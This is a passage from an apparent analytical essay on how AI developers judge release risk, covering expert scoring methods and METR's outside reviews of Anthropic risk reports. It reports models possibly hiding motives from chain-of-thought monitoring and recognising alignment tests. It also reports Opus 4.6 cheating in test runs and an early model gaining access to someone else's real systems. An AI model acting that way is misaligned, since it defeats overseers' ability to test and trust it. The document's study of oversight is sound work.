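which is better, although this person had no idea which releases were risky. Nobody could have known beforehand that 20 per cent was the right figure, so it serves as a benchmark and not as a rival forecast. An expert who could tell the releases apart, and had said 50 per cent for the four and 5 per cent for the rest, would have scored 0.052.

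The expert who estimated 5 per cent could have been unlucky. If her estimate was right for every release, and the releases were independent, four or more bypasses in 20 would happen about 1.6 per cent of the time. That is strong evidence against her estimate, but it took 20 releases to collect. A bypass in the first five releases would have shown very little, because at least one would happen 23 per cent of the time even if her estimate was correct.

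An expert can't expect to improve her Brier score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes the chance is 5 per cent, reporting 1 per cent to please her manager worsens her expected score.

The Brier score is useless for catastrophes because they are too rare. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 per release and another at 1 in 1,000, the second will have the better score after 20 releases without a catastrophe. A third expert who put the chance at zero would score better than both. The ranking would not change until the first catastrophe, when it would be too late for the score to help prevent it.

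Experts have to be scored on events nearer than a catastrophe, such as bypasses, unauthorised actions during internal use, or the model's improvement on a dangerous task within six months. Kahneman and Klein warned that experts can be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others, so a good record on bypasses doesn't show that an expert can judge the harm they would do. No score tests the expert's judgement of how a nearer event would lead to a catastrophe. Poor monitoring also makes experts who gave low estimates look more accurate than they are, because the company misses some of the bypasses. Still, an expert who is badly wrong about bypasses gives the decision-maker a reason to doubt her other judgements that depend on them.

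### Cooke's classical model

Scoring an expert on twenty frontier releases takes a long time, and the expert may have changed jobs by then. In the 1980s Roger Cooke and his colleagues devised a quicker way to score experts, now known as the classical model. Analysts have used it in studies of nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

The analyst mixes test questions, usually 10 to 15, with the questions the panel has to answer. The test questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5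 per cent of the true answers.

The analyst then counts how many true answers fell into each bin. With N test questions, if sᵢ is the share that fell into a bin and pᵢ the share that should have, the gap between them is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

A chi-square table with three degrees of freedom converts this into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Cooke calls that probability statistical accuracy. The expert also gets a score for informativeness, which is higher when she concentrates her probability in a small part of the possible range. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The analyst can also set a minimum for statistical accuracy and give anyone below it no weight.

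The table applies this to three imaginary experts who each answered ten test questions. The informativeness scores are invented, and the rest follows from the formula.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 80% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 19.5% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.5% |

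Carla's ranges were the narrowest, and they missed the truth six times in ten when they should have missed it about once in ten. Her ranges were three times as informative as Ana's, but this hardly helps her because statistical accuracy varies much more than informativeness. Real experts often perform like Ben or Carla. About three-quarters of the 530 experts whom Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi reviewed had a statistical accuracy below 0.05.

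A frontier developer could fairly easily write test questions, such as how many of 200 unseen attack prompts will get through a new classifier, or what the model will score after two more weeks of work on its tools. Questions about successive versions of one model would partly measure the same thing, but the calibration formula treats them as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

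### Does weighting the experts help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared panels of experts weighted by their performance on test questions with equally weighted panels in 33 professional studies. The performance-weighted panel had the better combined score on those same questions in 32 of the studies. An earlier collection gave a similar result, 44 out of 45. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison favours Cooke's method because it judges the result with his own formula and tests the weights on the same questions used to set them.

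Other researchers therefore tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the panel's answer to the missing question. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

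Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. In his example, one expert puts the chance of a coin landing heads at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight, so the panel's probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the panel's probability for the missing tail falls to 0.32. Removing an observation always shifts weight towards whoever predicted it worst. This is a good criticism of Clemen's test, but it doesn't show that weighting works.

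Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80 per cent of the test questions and checked them on the remaining 20 per cent, for every possible split. Weighting did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in a later update. But the advantage lay in informativeness, meaning narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted panels' average statistical accuracy was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Perfect calibration would give an average of 0.5, so the difference is modest, but it isn't an improvement. A panel estimating starfish may accept slightly worse calibration for much narrower ranges, but a narrow range that leaves out the truth is more dangerous when a panel is deciding whether to release a model.

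These comparisons still use Cooke's formula, and he is an author of both. One result that avoids the formula comes from Eggstaff and colleagues' larger analysis of older studies, in which the truth was closer to the weighted panel's middle estimate than to the equally weighted panel's in 74 per cent of 75 million comparisons. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, who had no stake in the method, applied it to the reef predictions in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They found that the best weighted versions had higher combined scores than equal weights because they were more informative, but warned that improvement is not guaranteed in any particular case.

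Ten questions are also very few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts could get either no weight or all of it, depending on which 13 of the 16 test questions were used to set the weights.

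Cooke and his colleagues have a partial answer. They shuffled the experts' answers at random within each panel, a thousand times per study, to see how much the experts would differ by luck alone. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. So some experts are better at this than others, at least on test questions. They concede that the advantage might not extend to the questions a panel cares about if it came from something peculiar to the test questions. Analysts usually can't check this, because they turn to experts when they can't observe the answer.

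For a release panel, the safest use of test questions is probably to identify experts whose ranges miss the true answer far too often, and to show the decision-maker the weighted and unweighted answers side by side. Experts given zero weight should stay in the record, since someone who is bad at giving ranges may still have noticed a real fault in the model.

### Conditions for withdrawing the model

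The team also has to decide before release what would make it withdraw the model, because afterwards customers depend on the model, the people who approved it have reputations to protect, and any single incident is easy to explain away. OpenAI already commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would fail. A withdrawal condition also specifies what observation would trigger action, who must act, how soon, and what they must do.

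The experts' predictions can help to set the condition. For example, the panel might put the chance of at least one serious bypass within 30 days at 5 per cent. The team can then calculate how often a condition would be met if that estimate is right, and how often it would be met if the estimate is badly wrong and bypasses occur about once a month.

| Condition within 30 days | Chance of meeting it if the panel is right | Chance if bypasses occur about once a month |
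|---|---|---|
| At least one serious bypass | 5% | 63% |
| At least two | 0.1% | 26% |

The figures assume that bypasses occur independently, but in practice one published method tends to inspire others. Withdrawing the model after a single bypass would be a mistake in one of every 20 releases where the panel was correct. Waiting for a second bypass would almost never lead to that mistake, but it would miss about three-quarters of the cases in which the panel was badly wrong. The team could reasonably take a milder step after the first bypass, such as limiting access to vetted customers while staff investigate, and withdraw the model after the second.

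Leaders can still ignore the condition or rewrite it when it should apply, but a dated copy at least lets others see that they have done so and ask why. None of this works once the developer has published the model's weights.

### Accountability that helps

A record also makes people answerable for what they wrote, but this doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when having to justify a judgement reduces bias, has no effect or increases it. Tetlock summed up the findings in an interview with Government Executive (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

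Accountability helps only if people learn of it before they make up their minds. They must also respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. They then look for flaws in their own reasoning, because they can't tell which objections the audience will raise. If they know the audience's opinion, the easiest course is to adopt it, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to spend their effort defending the commitment.

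Professionals under commercial pressure may behave worse than the volunteers in laboratory experiments. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

A release panel that reports to a chief executive with a launch date is close to the bad case, because everyone on the panel can guess which answer would be welcome. A company could reduce this pressure by collecting the private estimates before its leaders reveal their preference, and by telling the experts at the start that they will have to explain their reasons to a respected reader whose opinion they don't know. The second private round also helps, because an expert can raise a confidential estimate from 2 per cent to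 10 without embarrassment, but may keep defending an estimate given in front of the board.

Companies also have to choose between judging experts by their results and judging them by their reasoning. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the reasoning, then points out gaps in that research. With frontier releases, judging by results would mostly reward luck. But experts judged only on their reasoning can learn to produce good paperwork, as the team that prepared the Nimrod safety case did. Scored predictions about nearer events help with both problems, because they produce results often enough to be informative.

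### Uses in AI so far

Researchers have begun to use these methods to estimate risks from AI, mainly in cybersecurity. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an IDEA exercise in which cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking task an imaginary model could solve. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating this with harder tasks converted test scores into rough estimates of risk, a step that system cards usually leave to the reader's judgement.

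*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected estimates from nine cybersecurity experts over two rounds of the IDEA protocol. One model of ransomware attacks alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. Nine experts chosen for convenience are a weak basis for a risk figure. The estimates would also be hard to score afterwards, because criminals seldom reveal whether a language model helped them.

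More experts would help, but participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that meaningful estimates need people who know both the dangerous field and AI development, and that very few people do. Some researchers hope to use language models as experts instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models and found the weighting most useful when some of the models were unreliable. The workshop participants doubted that language models could supply the technical and novel knowledge that AI risk assessment requires.

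None of these studies was used to decide a release, and there seems to be no public record of a developer using Delphi, IDEA or Cooke's weights to do so. Developers publish little about how their panels deliberate, so some may use these methods privately. Anthropic came fairly close when it surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, because it asked about something that might happen within three months. To make the answers testable, Anthropic could have collected a private probability from each person, agreed on what would count as replacing a junior researcher, and given the model a junior researcher's work in May.

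## Who outside the company can check the judgement?

Forecasts and written dissents do little good if the only people who read them want to launch the model. An outsider who has seen the same evidence can ask questions that the company didn't think of or didn't want to pursue. Most of the public evidence on how well outside review works comes from METR, which reviewed five Anthropic risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed every time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it never accepted Anthropic's whole argument.

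### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic wrote the first of these assessments for practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that models the company had already deployed carried a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted draft, a critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data and answers to the reviewers' questions. To check those answers, the reviewers asked to interview employees who had not seen them. They had interviewed only one by the time they finished, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

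Anthropic's argument relied partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, known as its chain of thought. The company claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people monitoring that reasoning would probably notice if the model had motives of its own. METR replied that hiding a motive may not be a complex task. A model could learn in training not to mention it, and could learn to recognise tests in the same way. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Claude Opus 4's limited abilities.

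The review's most useful result came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that the model had not been penalised in training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour. Such penalties can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought without removing the intentions themselves. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Over the whole review, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant.

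In March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by the model. The reviewers saw all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but said it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. The reviewers expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial. They also listed misbehaviour, none of it severe, that made them doubt the tests were sensitive enough. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 of METR's own test runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

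Anthropic also told METR privately about problems with an experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. That made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the assessment after seeing a draft of the review, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR kept its two main complaints, that the model might have recognised the alignment tests and that Anthropic had little evidence to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR published a review of each version and recommends the earlier review, which shows the argument as Anthropic first sent it.

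METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was harsher. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR was able to read the questions. The lowest answer available for the most important question was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50 per cent, so Anthropic would have counted 16 noes even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent. One of the 16 had never answered the question directly, but Anthropic had counted that person as a no too. METR expected the company to correct this.

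METR also questioned whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the survey. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But research could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

The October 2026 review was much thinner. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal version of its August report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk is low. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that the reviewed section covers Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". They also list a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, but this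 is hardly an outside check, since Anthropic made Claude.

Two weeks later METR published a far deeper investigation. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It warned that the finding might hold only for well-specified, easily graded tasks, and its staff did not all agree.

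METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Research had sped up without full automation. In the spring, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking that possibility.

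| Review | What METR could see | Was the risk low? | What METR disputed | Already released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted draft, internal critique, one interview | Yes | That hidden motives would show in the chain of thought | Yes |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Yes | That the model couldn't hide bad goals from tests | Yes |
| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, internal monitoring | Yes | That the survey could rule out the danger | Yes |
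| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Yes | Methodology | Mythos 5 yes, "Model 2" not by August |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, internal data, interviews | Yes | Whether the models were still below the early-warning threshold | Some of them |

### What METR's agreement is worth

A reviewer's agreement is evidence only to the extent that the reviewer would have objected to a bad verdict. Suppose that a company's low-risk verdicts are right nine times in ten. A lenient reviewer endorses 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, while a strict reviewer endorses 80 per cent and 10 per cent. After an endorsement, the odds that the verdict is right are

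lenient: 9 × (0.95 / 0.60) ≈ 14 to 1  strict: 9 × (0.80 / 0.10) = 72 to 1

The lenient reviewer lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from 10 per cent to about 7, and the strict one lowers it to about 1.4. These figures are invented, and METR's five agreements don't show whether METR is lenient or strict, because the risk may have been low all five times. Its review of May 2026 is a better indication, because METR wrote that, without other evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more and might have called some of the flaws critical. A company could test its reviewers more directly by having someone plant a few false claims in a draft, then counting how many the reviewers find.

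METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but not its argument, and gave its own reasons for trusting the model. These included its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous science. Those are good reasons, but they don't fix Anthropic's method, which the company might want to use again on a model that nobody outside has tried. METR limited its May review to Opus 4.6 and less capable models and expressly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to partners in April. The review therefore offered no support for Anthropic's most recent release at the time, though it did give the company a reason to find better evidence before the next one.

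A lack of known incidents can also mislead outside reviewers. In August 2026, while Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that their earlier search for hacking incidents had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set contained a fourth case in which Claude had gained access to somebody else's real systems. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR had therefore completed two reviews of the finished model without knowing about the incident, and had counted the lack of major incidents in public use in the model's favour.

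The fourth case might not have changed METR's verdict, because it happened in a misconfigured test and Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation. But it went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because outsiders were about to receive the transcripts. Preparing for an outside review can therefore expose mistakes before the reviewers have read anything. After finding the case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

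### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

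Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. They may publish their findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. But the company can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

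These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of March, May and October 2026. During the first two, however, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to conceal. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

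Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. An outside opinion could matter a great deal on this subject, because Anthropic's biologists cannot safely publish much of their evidence.

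OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them good choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents it as meeting a different commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI intends this first phase to lead to the access Altman promised.

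| Limit on the earlier reviews | What METR's new terms at Anthropic change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| METR depended on material that the company selected | METR staff can look for themselves | Customer data, privileged material and model design are closed |
| Anthropic could veto publication | It can't veto METR's findings | Evaluators in the lowest tier still need approval |
| Anthropic could redact evidence | Redactions must be narrow, and METR can dispute them | Readers still can't see what is missing |
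| Reviews came after release | METR can see problems earlier | METR can't delay a release |
| Few people were qualified to review | Six of them now work inside | They face a far larger company |
| Anthropic chose its reviewer | Nothing | Anthropic can choose another |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and close social ties with the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. Some relationships that are common in this small field would require an accountant to withdraw from auditing a firm.

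METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR meets the financial condition more clearly than the operational one. But Gyges goes too far in treating the whole arrangement as close to worthless. Under weaker terms, METR had already got Anthropic to correct its account of how it trained a model, and had published a conclusion about the early-warning threshold that was awkward for a company about to sell its shares.

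The shortage of reviewers is a harder objection to answer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects six researchers with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with what an employee has to read. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assessed the danger of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR's staff share a blind spot, all four developers could pass its review because of the same error.

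### When readers have to trust the reviewer

Giving outside evaluators deeper access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. METR saw a great deal when it investigated AI research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

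Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. That is a serious reason, but a company that mainly wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. He added that this investigation began before the embedded team and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how the new limits on redaction will work.

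Readers of that assessment are in much the same position as a chief executive whose experts can't fully explain the conclusion they drew from the evidence. METR has less reason than Anthropic to want a particular answer, which makes its judgement more credible. It is still a holistic judgement about evidence that others can't examine.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in her own name, worries that outside auditors can't check a company's judgement that its model is safe. She argues that AI companies mostly don't make clear claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, though people talk about auditing as if they did, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can verify that a company ran a test, but not that passing it makes the model safe.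 She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence behind their judgements, because researchers can't develop safety standards without seeing it.

Her argument implies that the standards body the industry is planning could fairly soon standardise what companies record and disclose, such as how they elicited a model's abilities or how many suspicious transcripts they checked by hand. Standards for how much risk is acceptable, or for what evidence would show that a model's risk is acceptable, would take longer. If companies wrote them now, they would largely be turning their present judgements into rules.

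### Checks that don't need an invitation

Every outside reviewer of Anthropic has had access because the company allowed it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz examined that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still reviewed parts of the August report, but under agreements with the company.

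State law could change this. The main attraction of an audit law such as Illinois's is that developers can't decline the audit. The scope of the audit matters as much as the auditor's access. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. California's approach, a public registry of auditors, could help buyers and regulators find qualified people and could expose conflicts of interest. But a registry can't create expertise, and if developers still choose and pay their auditors from the list, the auditors will have some reason to be lenient.

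None of these reviewers can stop a release. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the government should have that power. Officials forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 the same month, so the procedure for using such a power would be as important as the power itself. The procedure could set in advance what evidence officials need, how quickly they must decide, and how the developer can reply. It could also let a reviewer such as METR send its concerns to someone with authority to act on them.

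The procedure would also have to assign the burden of proof. A safety case requires the developer to show that a model is safe. If officials must instead show that it is dangerous before they can block it, gaps in the evidence favour release. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic seems to have had this weakness. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model and would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it stronger in some ways than a rival bill and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law at all. If a law removed state rules and gave officials a blocking power they could hardly ever use, the public might be less protected than before.

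### When staff resign

Employees know things that no embedded evaluator will find in six months of reading. If their objections fail inside the company, they can resign and speak publicly, as David Robinson did when he left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" and argued that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the companies' culture.

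Robinson's departure is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint, because he had seen how the company turned its evidence into published claims and gave up his job to say what he thought. Mowshowitz adds that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, so that worry doesn't explain his alarm. But his criticism was of the company's culture in general, so a decision-maker can't use it to identify which claim about Astra is wrong, and he made it after the model was released. The company also lost someone who might have objected to the next release. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week. Whatever the grounds, firings at such a moment may make colleagues more reluctant to voice doubts.

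Evaluators could hear those doubts much earlier if they could interview employees privately. In the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. The company's answer is a poor substitute for asking the employees, and METR now wants every developer to allow private interviews with staff. Before a launch like Astra's, an evaluator could then ask the person writing the system card which of its claims he would not defend.

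## Is it ever justified to release on judgement alone?

A developer can defend releasing a model without a complete safety case by making four claims. The first is that nobody can yet write a complete case for a frontier model, and the second is that holding back a useful model has downsides. The third is that experienced people can tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one, even if they can't set out all their reasons. The fourth is that if they are wrong, the company can correct the mistake. Each claim faces a serious objection, and the argument is much stronger for some releases than for others.

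### Whether anyone could write a complete case

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if AI progresses fast. Such a case is an argument that outsiders can audit, showing for example that a company has less than a 0.25 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He estimated that companies have less than a 20 per cent chance of producing one if they build, within four years, AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all work done on a computer.

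Security is one obstacle, because the company would have to stop the most capable states from stealing the model's weights. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, cites RAND's view that this level of security is not currently possible.

Scheming is the other obstacle. Greenblatt gives about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence on scheming will all look favourable, and even then he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3 per cent. The company would have to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent, for instance with monitoring that stops a scheming model from doing damage. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold cut is infeasible for a company that has to stay competitive. He optimistically estimates that earlier AI systems could add the equivalent of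 six years of safety work. But five of those years would come from systems that might sabotage the work, so the company would need a safety case for them first.

These are one researcher's guesses about extreme risks from very powerful AI, so they don't show that a complete case is impossible for a weaker model or a narrow release. But Greenblatt also says it may be much easier to gather enough evidence to convince an expert who studies it for a long time than to write an argument that strangers can check. This could be a real example of good reasons that are hard to write down, which Buhl and colleagues found hard to imagine.

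Even if nobody can write a complete safety case, releasing the model may still be unacceptable. An engineer who can't work out whether a bridge will stand has a reason to keep it closed. The developer can fairly reply that demanding an impossible document amounts to banning every frontier model, including those that pose little danger, until the science is good enough to produce one. But this only shows that someone has to compare what would be lost by waiting with the risk of releasing the model.

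### What holding back costs

While a company waits, people go without a tool that could help them. The delay can also hurt security, since Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to repair their systems before similar models became widely available. But most of the benefits are only delayed, and most of the company's lost sales are not a loss to the public. If a competitor already sells a model that is nearly as good, the public loses very little.

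Developers reply that a careful company that holds back just hands the lead to others, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is more about influence than about the product. If a competitor's model is a close substitute, withholding a model prevents little harm, because criminals can use the competitor's, but the careful company would lose money, staff and a say in how the industry behaves. It therefore has to show that it will use its position well, which is hard to predict and which its own leaders can easily overestimate.

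Karnofsky rejects the idea that a company could start a general slowdown by pausing first. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would treat its pause as an opportunity. He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it could no longer show that its model was unlikely to help with weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that outsiders would see a pause then as a false alarm.

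In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objected that Karnofsky treats political will as fixed, although Anthropic's leaders could help to create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. A commenter who defended the policy answered a similar complaint by arguing that Anthropic already presses for regulation when it publishes risks, states what safeguards the whole industry needs and invites outside review. Another reader pointed to the fortune that Anthropic's leaders stand to make. That financial interest doesn't refute Karnofsky's argument, and Greenblatt, who was not working for a developer, also thought that the more responsible companies probably shouldn't stop on their own. But the financial interest is a good reason for someone other than the company's leaders to judge whether the argument applies.

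Whether release on judgement alone is justified also depends on how long the company would otherwise have to wait. A pause of several years could ruin a leading developer, but the threat of losing the race doesn't excuse skipping a two-week test. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 and still released a new flagship in November.

Anthropic's policy puts some limits on the argument. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. And if Anthropic clearly leads with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These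 conditions are useful, although Anthropic decides whether it is in the lead.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What the experts would have to know

Experts get almost no feedback on how likely a release is to cause a catastrophe, so it is doubtful that they can tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. Ziosi and colleagues also find that experts have no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to draw on. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, doubts that the right experts are involved. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he says that in three and a half years at the company he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague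 who had worked on keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down.

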